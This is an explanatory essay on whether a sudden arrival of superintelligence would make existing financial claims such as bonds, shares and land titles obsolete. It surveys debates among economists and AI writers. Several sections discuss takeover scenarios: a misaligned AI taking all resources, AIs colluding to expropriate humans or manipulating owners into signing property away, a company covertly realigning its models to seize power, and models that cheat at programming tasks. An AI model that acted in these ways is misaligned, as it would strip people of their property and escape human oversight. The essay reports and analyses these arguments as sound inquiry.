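# Whether a Sudden Transition to Superintelligence Would Make Existing Financial Claims and Institutions Obsolete

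## What a financial claim is and four ways it could become obsolete

A financial claim is a legally enforceable right to future payments or to a share of what an asset earns. Bank deposits, government bonds and company shares are all financial claims, and pension funds' holdings consist almost entirely of such claims. They all depend on banks, courts, registers and tax offices continuing to function. Some AI researchers expect machines far more capable than any person within a few years. They disagree with each other, and with economists, about whether the claims people hold today would still be worth anything afterwards.

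Writers often use terms for advanced AI loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, though sources differ on the exact threshold. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it outperforms people at everything. A sudden transition is a move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or a few years, faster than laws and institutions usually adapt.

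The speed of the transition matters because financial claims last a long time. A 30-year bond issued in 2026 matures in 2056. If superintelligence took forty years to arrive, every US Treasury bond now outstanding would mature first, and legislatures would have decades to rewrite property law. If the transition were sudden, people would still hold claims written for a different economy.

### What money, bonds, shares and land titles depend on

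Most money is somebody's debt. McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), in *Money in the modern economy*, describe financial assets as claims on someone else, and money as a special IOU that everybody trusts. At the end of 2013, 97% of the money held by the British public was in bank deposits, which are IOUs from commercial banks. Depositors can exchange these for banknotes, which are IOUs from the central bank, redeemable only for other banknotes. The value of banknotes therefore depends on confidence that somebody will accept them for goods. The state supports that confidence by accepting its currency for taxes, holding inflation down and guaranteeing deposits up to a limit. The Bank of England's *Why does money depend on trust?* describes how that confidence failed during Zimbabwe's hyperinflation in the 2000s, when people refused to use the country's banknotes.

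A nominal bond is a promise to pay fixed sums of money on fixed dates. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Bonds* page lists terms of 20 or 30 years, with interest paid at a fixed rate every six months. The U.S. Code's *Payment of obligations and interest on the public debt* pledges the government's faith to pay "in legal tender", which means dollars rather than a set quantity of goods such as bread or electricity. A government that borrows in its own currency can hardly run out of it while its central bank cooperates, so the bigger worry is how much the money will buy.

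The bond also depends on record-keeping, since the Treasury now issues it only in electronic form. The Federal Reserve Banks keep accounts for large institutions, and many savers hold their bonds through a bank or broker. Under a federal regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces, these savers can exercise their rights only through the intermediary, and neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve Banks owe them any obligation. The Treasury, which issues the debt, also writes most of the rules governing rights against the United States, through its regulations and offering terms, according to the eCFR's *Laws governing a Treasury book-entry security, TRADES, and security interests or entitlements*.

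An inflation-linked bond adds protection against rising prices. In the American version, described on the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* page, the principal rises and falls with the Consumer Price Index, and the Treasury pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted principal. At maturity the holder gets the adjusted or original principal, whichever is greater. The yield on these bonds is the most direct measure of the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. Holders rely on everything a nominal bondholder relies on, and also on the statistics office's basket of goods resembling what they want to buy. If AI made most of the basket cheap while land became expensive, the index might fall just when a holder who wanted land needed more money.

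A shareholder is promised much less. Common stock entitles its owner to vote at shareholder meetings and receive dividends, according to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's *Stocks* page, but the dividends depend on profits and on the board's decision to pay them. If the company is liquidated, common shareholders collect only after creditors and preferred shareholders, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The United Nations' *Financial account*, a chapter of its national accounting rules, treats shares as claims on a company's net worth with no fixed amount. So a shareholder needs a profitable company, directors who respect the vote, a register that lists them as an owner, and a court that can make the directors obey.

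A land title is different because nobody owes the landowner anything. It is a right to use a piece of ground and to keep other people off it. No debtor can default on it, but it still needs a register, a court to settle disputes and police to remove trespassers. McLeay and colleagues point out that if everyone in an economy pooled their assets and debts, all the financial claims would cancel out and only things like land, houses and machines would remain. Wiping out every bond and share would not, by itself, destroy any factories or data centres, but it would change who has a right to what they produce.

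### One bond and one shareholding, four ways to lose them

"Obsolete" can mean at least four things when people apply it to a claim:

1. **Cancellation.** The law abolishes the claim.
2. **Non-enforcement.** The claim stays on the books, but nobody makes the debtor or the company honour it.
3. **Price collapse.** The claim is still good in court, but its market price falls to almost nothing.
4. **Loss of use.** The claim pays in full, and the money buys nothing the holder still needs.

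A rupture is a transition after which most existing financial claims are not honoured or have no value to their holders. A repricing is a large change in the value of a claim that remains legally valid. A price collapse is a kind of repricing, though the distinction might not matter to a saver who had lost 99% of their wealth.

Suppose a saver holds two investments on the day of the transition, each worth $1,000. One is a new 30-year Treasury bond. In an example from CME Group, the futures exchange operator, such a bond with a 6% rate pays $30 every six months and returns the principal after 30 years. The other investment is shares in a large, long-established company.

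**Cancellation.** American law makes it hard to cancel the bond. In 1933 Congress voided the clauses in existing bonds that promised payment in gold. John Perry owned a $10,000 Liberty Bond with such a clause, and after the government reduced the gold content of the dollar he demanded $16,931.25. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to repudiate its own debts, but it awarded Perry nothing beyond the face value. The government had lawfully withdrawn gold coin from circulation and restricted its export, so gold would have been of little more use to him than paper, and he had not shown that his $10,000 had lost buying power. The Court measured his loss in an economy that new laws had already changed. A legislature facing superintelligence could similarly leave every bond valid while changing the laws governing the economy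 around it.

Congress could nationalise the company, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the saver just compensation for the shares. The saver would then hold dollars instead of shares, and would be as exposed as the bondholder to whatever happened to the dollar.

**Non-enforcement.** The bond looks weaker here because the same government owes the debt and enforces it. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Perry opinion says that Congress has no duty to provide a remedy through the courts, and that the debt still binds "the conscience of the sovereign" without such a remedy. The Treasury could stop paying even though every electronic entry remained in place.

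With the shares, the debtor is the company and the enforcer is the state. If the directors ignore a shareholder vote or move the company's best assets elsewhere, the saver can ask a court to stop them. That works only while the state is able and willing to overpower the company. So the two investments are vulnerable to opposite shifts in power. A government that took control of superintelligence might no longer need lenders and stop paying them, yet go on policing companies as before. If a company became more powerful than the government, bondholders would depend on a debtor that might struggle to collect taxes. Shareholders would still own the company on paper, but the courts might be unable to enforce their rights.

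**Price collapse.** A bond's interest payments never change, but its price can, as the personal finance site Bankrate notes. The reason is that buyers compare the bond with whatever else they could earn. If the going rate is r a year, buyers divide each payment by (1 + r/2) once for every half-year they must wait for it, and the price is the sum of the results. For the shares, a standard shortcut is next year's dividend divided by (r − g), where g is the yearly growth of dividends. Let the holding pay $30 next year, with dividends growing at 3%, and ignore the extra return that investors usually want for the risk of shares. Very fast economic growth would probably raise interest rates, and the two investments would then respond like this:

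| Interest rate | Bond | Shares, if dividend growth stays at 3% | Shares, if dividend growth rises as much as the interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 12% | $515 | $333 | $1,000 |
| 30% | $200 | $111 | $1,000 |
| 60% | $100 | $53 | $1,000 |

The shares can do worse than the bond or far better, depending on whether the company benefits from the growth. If it owns chip factories or power stations that superintelligence makes more valuable, the share price could rise many times over. But a rival's AI might make its products useless, and the shares could then fall to zero even if interest rates don't change. The bond has no such upside because its payments are fixed, but higher interest rates alone are unlikely to make it worthless. For its price to fall to $10, the rate would have to reach about 600% a year, which would require runaway inflation or an economy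 that grew several-fold every year.

A saver who never sells also still collects $30 every six months. If shop prices have not changed, that money buys what she planned to buy. She is now poor compared with people whose assets rose in value, and whether that makes her claim obsolete depends on what she was saving for. She can probably still buy groceries, but she will have trouble buying a flat near her children if those people are bidding for it too.

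**Loss of use.** This can happen in at least three ways, and they are not equally bad for the saver.

Inflation is the familiar way for a claim to become obsolete. McLeay and colleagues report that German prices doubled 38 times in the five years after the First World War, so something that had cost one mark came to cost more than 300 billion. A nominal bond can pay every dollar it promised during such an inflation and still leave its holder with almost nothing of value. An inflation-linked bond should hold its value if the index tracks prices accurately and the Treasury keeps paying. Shares may hold theirs too, because companies can raise their prices.

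Abundance could also make a claim less useful. If machines supplied food, housing and medicine free, the bond would still pay $30, but the saver would have little reason to spend it. Linking the bond to inflation would not change that, though the saver would not really be worse off, at least as far as those goods are concerned. The shares might still be useful because, unlike the bond, they carry a vote, and a say in what a powerful company does could matter to someone who no longer needs its dividends.

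The last possibility is that some things stay scarce and whoever controls them stops selling them for dollars. A government might ration computing power by permit, for instance, or the owners of AI systems might trade only with each other. The bond would then pay in full, but the saver couldn't use the money to buy those things. A shareholder might have the same problem, unless the company was one that could still get them.

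### Four views of what would happen

Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) that property rights have always rested on power, so a superintelligence, or whoever controlled it, could ignore the old ones. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects money itself to become obsolete once technology can manufacture huge quantities of everything, a view that Hibbard summarises and disputes in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money* (2012). Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025) sets out a nearly opposite argument, in which AI does all the work, nobody can earn their way up, everyone's existing capital grows at the same rate, and whoever is rich at the transition stays rich. On the fourth view, courts and registries still recognise the old claims, but higher interest rates and new competitors remove most of their value.

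## The view that whoever controls superintelligence could ignore old claims

In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen argues against the expectation that shares in AI companies will become tradable for moons and galaxies. He thinks property rights are only entries in government databases, that people already routinely ignore these rights, and that an owner who faces somebody much more powerful will probably lose what he owns. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weak, so the Spanish took their gold. Lermen does not expect that the head of an AI company who had a superintelligence loyal to himself would resign if the board pointed out its legal right to remove him.

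Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Property rights last only while somebody with enough power enforces them.
2. A superintelligence would be more powerful than all existing courts, police forces and armies.
3. The AI itself, or one small group directing it, would hold that power before anyone else could match it.
4. Whoever held it would have little reason to honour existing claims.

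Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that whoever controlled superintelligence *could* ignore existing claims. To show that they *would*, Lermen also needs premise 4. The Aztec example makes this difference easy to miss, because the Spanish wanted the gold they were able to take. But people often don't take what they could. For example, most parents could empty a child's savings account, but few do. Motives depend on who is in control, so premise 4 needs a separate defence for a misaligned AI, for an AI that cares about everybody, and for an AI that obeys a particular company, state or group.

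Premise 3 matters because weak owners often keep valuable things when a stronger third party protects them. Iraq seized Kuwait's oilfields in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out the next year. If one AI or one group had overwhelming power, nobody could force it to return what it took.

### Where the argument comes from

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory, so it decides who owns what. One danger he lists is that an elite group or one person gets superintelligence first and appropriates enormous amounts of resources. He also thought a singleton might be permanently stable, in which case people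 whose claims it ignored could not wait for a later regime to restore them.

But a singleton could also be a democratic world republic, or a machine that guaranteed security in the background, hardly noticed by people. Such a machine might well protect land titles. Bostrom's concept therefore supports the claim that a controller could ignore old property claims, but leaves open whether it would.

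The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the premise about power for many years. In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, an audience member objected that an AI trying to make all the money in the world would have to deal with exchanges that people run at human speed, and that an AI going to war would need mines and factories. Yudkowsky replied that early humans had no access to ribosomes, the machinery with which cells make proteins, so they built factories instead, and that an AI could likewise bypass human infrastructure. He gave the example of an AI that emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory and gets the proteins it wants within 72 hours. If he is right, banks and exchanges would have little leverage over a superintelligence, because it would soon stop needing them. It would still have to pay the laboratory, so money would matter at least until the first deliveries worked.

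His opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, doubted premise 3. He said innovation mostly comes from many small improvements, so one team is unlikely to get a vast lead over the others.

Zvi Mowshowitz recently made this argument in *Dos Capital*, responding to an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who expect ownership of capital to matter more than ever. He lists the assumptions they state and others he thinks they leave unstated. Together, these include that humanity survives and thrives, that people keep most of the capital and invest it sensibly although machines outthink them, and that private property claims hold forever and at any scale. He writes that if all of this is granted, it is basic maths that a few investors end up owning galaxies, but he doesn't see why anyone would grant it. He quotes Yudkowsky comparing a human title deed to a crayoned index card waved at the sea.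 He also notes that the essay proposes heavy taxes on wealth, which he calls the nice way of not respecting private property.

Mowshowitz is right that the assumption needs defending, but that doesn't show it is false. The people he quotes mostly express disbelief, and the fuller arguments are about what particular controllers would want.

### Misaligned AI that leaves owners with nothing

Lermen asks his readers to imagine being the superintelligence. It can keep the universe and use it as it likes, or it can hand the universe to humans, do what they ask, and perhaps be replaced by another AI later. He expects it to keep the universe. Scott Alexander, whose writing Lermen was partly answering, agrees in the comments that if AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything. Another commenter considers this conclusion hasty because the outcome depends on what the misaligned AI wants.

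*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that a superintelligence would have to want to leave people alone, even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources, whereas a common hope is that having so much would be reason enough. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so an AI that captured all the Sun's light would give up that fraction of it by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the $170 billion that Bernard Arnault owned is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to anyone who asks.

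An AI with even a slight fondness for people could easily spare the energy to keep them alive. Yudkowsky estimates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But honouring everyone's bonds is a much bigger favour than keeping everyone alive, and it is hard to see why a slight fondness for humans would make an AI care about the difference between a large shareholder and a small one.

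Yudkowsky argues that the law of comparative advantage does not protect owners' property from a superintelligence. He accepts Ricardo's law, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. In his example, both countries need hot dogs and buns, and trade cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But the law concerns the best use of each side's labour, and the weaker side's labour may be worth less than the land that side occupies. Europeans in the Americas, he notes, did not find it most profitable to trade peacefully and leave the inhabitants their land. A saver is in a worse position than a worker, because all she has to offer is her title to things that the AI could take.

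Several superintelligences might want property rules among themselves, and human owners might hope that the same rules would protect them. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against relying on this. AIs need not think of taking from humans as theft, just as someone who watches a farmer collect eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer would rob his neighbours. AIs might also trust each other by means that humans can't use, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a third AI to represent them both.

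The same supplement imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares are fairly confident that the humans would take over, though nobody could say on what day. The humans in this city have no oversight, unlike the adults who manage small children's shares today. Those adults are far more capable than the children and still mostly honest, but they are subject to the courts. The mouse analogy holds as long as premise 3 is true.

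Mowshowitz also argues that AIs could hardly do business if the law barred them from owning property, but that if they could own it, they would earn the best returns and end up with all the capital, even if they respected every human's property rights along the way. He thinks they might then agree to expropriate the humans while respecting one another's property.

Owners might lose their property even if a superintelligence obeyed the letter of the law. Lermen thinks it could get people to sign their property away in some legally binding way. If a saver signed a valid contract transferring shares to the AI, a court applying the law would enforce it.

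The economist Henry Thompson disputes premise 4 even for an AI that is both misaligned and all-powerful. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he finds that such an AI would tax people rather than take everything, provided it is patient and what they produce stays useful to it. This is somewhat reassuring for people who produce things but much less so for bondholders, because the AI holds back in order to keep people working, and it could wipe out an old debt without making anyone less productive.

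### AI that serves everyone and redistributes

If the AI instead acts in humanity's interests, Lermen sees no reason for it to preserve the arbitrary distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. Someone who bought AI shares in 2025 may have done no more for humanity than someone who spent the same money on a roof. An impartial AI with a vastly larger economy to divide would be unlikely to divide it according to existing shareholdings.

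Alexander replies that this is possible but very hard, and that hardly anyone is trying to build it. He says mainstream alignment researchers are not working on it and thinks companies have no reason to change course. Other commenters disagree about the difficulty. One thinks that if the transition goes well, it will be because AI systems come to care about goodness in general rather than obediently follow a document. Another cites Yudkowsky's view that getting an AI to do anything at all without subverting its creator's intent is the hard part of alignment, and morality isn't.

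Lermen reaches this conclusion rather quickly, since a benevolent AI could regard the distribution of wealth as arbitrary and still think that promises are worth keeping. People retire, lend money and have children relying on promised payments, and breaking those promises would hurt them. So the AI might leave ordinary savings alone and take only the largest fortunes. It might also cancel all claims and give savers an income far above what their bonds and shares would have paid. Savers would probably welcome that exchange even though it made their claims obsolete, and most people who hold claims today could be better off.

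Voters could do something similar without a benevolent AI. Mowshowitz expects that if meaningful democratic control survived as the world headed for extreme inequality, voters would demand massive redistribution, including taxes on the largest concentrations of wealth or outright confiscation.

### AI that obeys a company, a state or a small group

The AI might also obey particular people, in which case premise 4 is a claim about them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author calls work in progress, describes how one project could come to run the world. The project has to decide whose instructions its AGI will follow, and the most obvious choice is its own governing board. If the AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed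 and stop anyone else from developing a rival. Nobody could then compel the project to give power back, though it could choose to, for instance by handing the model to political leaders.

Which claims survived would depend on who controlled the superintelligence. In the Forethought note, a chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or start ignoring them. If he did none of these, those shareholders would control something close to a world government. Their shares would then be worth more than any shares in history, and they could decide what a Treasury bond was worth.

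Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to get this far, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once the company's growing power becomes clear. Both of the saver's investments would then depend on that government.

Mowshowitz expects most small groups in control of superintelligence to redistribute some wealth, while keeping control and letting inequality grow. He describes support for people without leverage as charity, even when a government provides it. The saver might live well on this support, but the amount she received would not depend on her bond.

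The group might also divide the gains according to existing shareholdings, since everybody already knows who owns what. This is conceivable if its members feel answerable to shareholders. It seems less likely if they have just seized power from everyone else, because people who plot together would more naturally divide the gains among themselves.

Alexander's main reply to Lermen is about this kind of AI. AI companies train their models to follow specifications, which are documents that set out how the models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Alexander expects future specifications to keep giving models the sort of instructions one would give a good remote worker, such as to serve users well, obey national law, and defer to some sort of corporate board. He thinks the government would get a place on that board once it understood the implications for national security. He also doubts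 there will be much time to change this approach between the arrival of AI that resembles a good remote worker and the arrival of superintelligence.

On this account, policymakers get excellent advice from their obedient superintelligences, and the new form of government grows out of the old one. Money could keep its value because the people in charge are rich and want to preserve the present order. A communist revolution would also be as hard to organise as ever, and there would be less time to organise it.

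Alexander attacks premise 3 as well as premise 4, because in his story no small group has the AI to itself. He describes what a chief executive of OpenAI would need to seize power personally. The chief executive would have to replace the alignment team with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, since a mistake could destroy the world. The new team would have to alter every important model, probably over months, without a colleague asking questions or a whistleblower going to the government. OpenAI would also need such a large lead that all the other companies and countries combined could not stop the takeover. Alexander compares this to a hospital chief executive who wants his hospital to poison the 1% of patients he doesn't like.

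One commenter answered that the whole company might align the AI to its own interests and against everyone else's, which is easier to imagine because the chief executive wouldn't have to deceive his staff. Others doubted that the models follow their specifications, because they sometimes cheat at programming tasks. A defender replied that training rewards cheating on those tasks, and that the models mostly follow the specification elsewhere. Alexander conceded that no current form of alignment works in every situation. He claimed only that if humanity survives, this may be the approach that somebody got to work.

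Lermen objects that OpenAI designed its Model Spec for chatbots, and that training a model on it is far from making a superintelligence want to follow it. He also points out that the Model Spec tells the model not to act as an enforcer of laws or morality. This may be his most damaging point about property rights, because an AI could obey the law itself and still not intervene when the people it worked for ignored a shareholder vote. Someone else would have to stop those people, and no court or army could if premise 2 is right.

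The last exchange under the post was about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write and cites in his reply. In one of its endings, an Oversight Committee of government and business leaders controls the AI. A commenter saw the committee as a new ruling class that had pushed the shareholders aside, much as barbarian lords replaced the Roman patricians. Alexander answered that nobody could take control without the cooperation of part of the existing system, perhaps including some of OpenAI's biggest shareholders, and that such people might keep money around for some of the reasons the present system does. The two readings are compatible, since the saver could keep receiving dividends even if her vote had no effect, though only until the committee decided to stop them.

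### Reasons a controller might honour old claims anyway

Some replies apply no matter who is in control. Thompson notes that economists have found people cooperating in a huge variety of settings with no state to enforce their agreements, which counts against premise 1. But those people could usually harm each other or refuse to deal again, and it isn't clear that humans could do either to a superintelligence. Guive Assadi disputes premise 4 in *The case for AI property rights*, arguing that the other 49 American states could expropriate Alaska but don't, mainly because it would undermine trust in all property.

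Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that pessimists underestimate the institutional dynamics that have steered liberal societies past earlier predictions of crisis. Their evidence comes from societies in which voters, firms and rival states could all resist those in power. It is good evidence about a transition that leaves many centres of power in place, but much weaker evidence about one that leaves a single centre.

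Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, aims to keep many centres of power in place by having AI companies sell shares to people and governments all over the world. Powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure that might undermine the rules protecting their other property. He would also spread data centres across several countries, which could confiscate them if the United States broke its promises, and he mentions hardware that several parties acting together could disable remotely.

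*Open global investment comparisons and criticisms*, which compares governance proposals, records the objection that investors lack strong property rights in some countries, such as China. Safeguards such as foreign shareholders and foreign data centres would also have to be working before any project had a decisive lead, because they can restrain a company only while it still needs investors and computing power. After that, the project could ignore them, along with existing bonds and land titles.

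## The view that abundance would leave money without a use

Elon Musk expects savings to become pointless without anyone taking them away. In July 2026 Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, told The Economist that money would not matter by 2036. He was answering a question about how his companies would make the profits their shareholders were hoping for, according to Bellofiore and Vertova (2026), in *The billionaire who did away with money*. He reasons that people want money for goods and services, so once AI and robots produce more of both than anyone could consume, money has no purpose (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). In the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he calls "amazing abundance" the most likely outcome, unless something like a world war prevents it.

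On a podcast in January 2026, Musk also told listeners not to worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away, Fortune reported. In *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*, Pavithran quotes a later post in which Musk called saving for the distant future "pointless", and points out that his January advice depended on his predictions about AI coming true. OpenAI has given its investors a milder warning about the future role of money.

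### How prices could fall towards zero

The price of a chair covers wages, energy, materials, wear on machines and profit. The prices of the timber and the machines in turn cover the wages of loggers and engineers, and so on down the supply chain. The economist Philip Trammell said in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that nothing has yet been completely automated at every stage of its supply chain. Even for American computers and electronics, only about half of the value added along the whole chain goes to capital. If machines did every job at every stage, the price would no longer include any wages.

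Machines would also become cheaper because they could build each other. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell, Forethought, 2026) gives a simple equation for this. If K is the number of robots, A is how many new robots each could build in a year, s is the share of their time they spend building, and δ is the share that wear out each year, then next year's stock is K(1 + sA − δ). Suppose each robot spends all its time building and makes one new robot a year, while 10% wear out. The stock then grows by 90% a year, and after ten years there are about 600 times as many robots. Some of them could build power stations, which would make energy cheap as well.

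Prices follow costs down only where producers compete, so a company with a patent or a monopoly could keep its price high while its costs vanished. But the prices of ordinary goods that many companies could make would fall with costs. On this reasoning, Musk expects deflation to be a bigger problem than inflation and thinks governments should simply "issue people cheques", according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

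Deflation would at first make dollar claims more valuable. After a 99% fall in prices, the $30 that a Treasury bond pays every six months would buy what $3,000 bought before. Musk imagines people ignoring dollars because a few of them buy everything they want, which is the reverse of Zimbabwe's hyperinflation. Borrowers would fare much worse, since a mortgage stays the same size in dollars while the wages meant to repay it disappear.

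Central banks try to prevent deflation, though, and sending everyone cheques is one way to do it. If they kept average prices steady while manufactured goods became nearly free, other prices would have to rise a lot. Much of the new money would probably go into land and whatever else robots couldn't make. The fixed payments on a bond would then buy plenty of manufactured goods but very little land.

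### What prices would still ration

Fredrik N. G. Andersson, an economist at Lund University, thinks Musk's idea is worth taking seriously but doubts the ten-year timeline. In LUSEM's *Musk, Marx and a future without money*, he argues that money is largely a response to scarcity. If scarcity were radically reduced, people would no longer need money to determine how much they may consume. But robots that can build millions of homes cannot make more land in central Stockholm, London or New York, and energy, minerals and people's attention are also finite. In Gudmundsson's *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* (2026), Andersson adds that not everyone who wants a beach plot, a Van Gogh or a particular vintage of wine can have one.

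Andersson concludes that somebody must decide who gets such things. That doesn't quite prove that money survives, because a government could hand out beach plots by lottery or permit. But people want different things, as The Daily Economy's *Even Elon's Techno-Utopia Won't Make Money Meaningless* points out. A lottery winner who gets the beach plot might prefer the Van Gogh, and unless she finds an art owner who wants a beach, she needs something she can accept for the plot and then exchange for the painting. To get rid of money, a government would have to ban such trades as well as hand out the goods.

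Hibbard had already named land and old paintings in 2012, but he put "intelligent matter" first, meaning brains and anything else that can think. He argued that if people could make themselves smarter by adding more of it, at least some would want an unlimited amount, so any finite supply would be scarce.

The market for computing power offers some support. Computation became cheaper so quickly for decades that Trammell jokes its value halves every 18 months. Yet Patel said in their interview that an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although better chips had appeared and the world had far more computing power. He attributes this to smarter models making each chip more useful. The high rents show that people can find new uses for a product faster than factories can supply it, though a few years of them during a building boom can't establish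 what happens in the long run.

Hibbard's other candidate was influence over public policy, which is one of what Trammell calls contest goods. The outcome of a lawsuit, a war or an advertising campaign depends on how much each side spends relative to the other. If both sides can afford a hundred times as many AI lawyers, neither can safely go back to the old number. Abundance therefore leaves such contests as expensive as before, at least until extra spending stops affecting who wins.

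Musk's own fortune illustrates this. He told the interviewer that his wealth gives him control over the direction of his companies for a while, and Bellofiore and Vertova compare this to a king who says the crown gives him only the ability to reign. The Economist reports that he holds more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX and wants them so that the company will pursue a colony on Mars even if short-term profits suffer. Making food and cars free would not give anyone else a say in that decision.

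#### Status and human company

Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* that as commodities become cheap, people will spend more on things whose value depends on a human having provided them, such as teaching, nursing or a meal from a particular cook. His precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Americans eat more than they did then, but they spend a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on other things.

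He also has experiments on the desire for exclusive things. When people learned that a random group of others would be unable to get a product, the amount they were willing to pay roughly doubled, although the product was identical and nobody would know who had bought it. In another experiment, where people bid for art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a human and 21% to one made by AI. These are small purchases by people who still have to pay for groceries, so we can infer little from the percentages about a world of superintelligence. But they are evidence that people pay partly for exclusivity, which robots cannot mass-produce.

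Trammell's essay shows how spending could shift towards whatever stays scarce. He supposes that people consume machine-made goods K and human services L, and that their satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

In a simple model, machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one. Prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit would bring, which is 10e^(−K) for goods and e^(−L) for services, where K and L are the amounts of each per person. Services stay at 1 per person because each person has only so many hours. When K is also 1, people spend 91% of their money on goods. At K = 5 they spend 48%, and at K = 10 about 1%. By then they have ten times as many goods as at the start, the goods are nearly free, and almost all their money goes on human services such as concerts. The same arithmetic applies to anything in fixed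 supply, including land.

Trammell doesn't expect abundance to leave money without a use, because people keep inventing new things to buy. In his comments on Imas's essay, he imagines a medieval Mongolian predicting that once everyone had enough horses, yurts and yogurt, all the money would go to singers. He notes that we are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. People might never tire of buying extra years of life, for example.

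The two economists disagree about what people will buy, which matters a great deal for wages but much less for whether money keeps a use. Musk's claim holds only if both economists are wrong, and people run out of new products to want and also stop competing for the old scarce ones. He is probably right that people would eventually have enough cars and clothes.

### A household after a 99% fall in prices

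Suppose a retired couple have $500,000 in savings and no other income. They rent a flat in a city and spend $50,000 a year. Of this, $40,000 goes on things that machines can produce, including the flat itself. The other $10,000 is the part of the rent that pays for the land under it.

Now the price of everything machines can produce falls by 99%. Total wealth, measured in dollars, grows tenfold, and ground rent in the city rises with it because richer people are bidding for the same streets. Ignoring interest and taxes, the couple's position changes like this:

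| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goods, services and the building | $40,000 a year | $400 a year |
| Ground rent | $10,000 a year | $100,000 a year |
| Total | $50,000 a year | $100,400 a year |
| How long the savings last in a bank deposit | 10 years | 5 years |
| How long they last in shares that grew with total wealth | 10 years | 50 years |

The couple could feed, clothe and entertain themselves for 1,250 years from the bank deposit, but they could stay in their flat for only five. If they moved somewhere with almost free land, they would never run short of money again. Whether they can go on living near their friends and grandchildren depends on their savings, and therefore heavily on whether they held deposits or shares. If they had owned the flat, they would need only $400 a year to stay.

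Varghese's *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* makes the same point about ordinary budgets. Robots might make an apartment block cheaper to build, but rent near a child's school would still depend on how many homes are there and how many people want them.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about land. If wealth and ground rent only doubled, the couple's total bill would fall to $20,400, and it would stay below the old $50,000 until ground rent had risen about fivefold. Trammell and Patel doubt that ordinary houses will gain so much value. Patel says a house is valuable now because its land is close to other people, which may matter far less once people are no longer central to production, and Trammell doubts that the rich will bid up the price of such houses. City land might then become cheap along with everything else, which would make Musk's forecast look better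 for this couple, although they still couldn't buy scarce goods such as a Van Gogh.

### Who supplies people who own nothing

So the need to save for basic consumption could well disappear even if money stays in use. The Daily Economy, which rejects Musk's forecast, accepts that wages could stop being the main way people get access to goods. In the example, $400 a year covers everything except land. Sending that amount to each of America's roughly 130 million households would cost about $52 billion a year, less than 1% of current federal spending.

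Bellofiore and Vertova accuse Musk of confusing the ability to produce things with the right to have them. They point out that the world can already grow enough food for everyone, yet people still starve. Lichtenberg reports that the investor Vinod Khosla, who broadly shares Musk's optimism about the technology, amended the forecast on the same grounds, saying that money won't matter in 2036, but only if politics permits the abundance.

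Musk's answer is a "universal high income" that governments would pay to everyone, and he says he is fine with paying "trillions in tax". Imas worries that if nobody needs people's labour, they will depend on whichever politician controls the payment. Today they can sell their labour whoever is in power. He thinks giving people shares would be safer in this respect, though it is hard to know which companies to include. Musk also told The Economist that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, which would make the problem worse, because the payments would then continue only if the AI systems in charge allowed them.

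A payment from one government would also leave people out. Varghese asks which country would pay readers who work in the United Arab Emirates and plan to retire abroad, and whether they would qualify based on where they had worked or where they lived.

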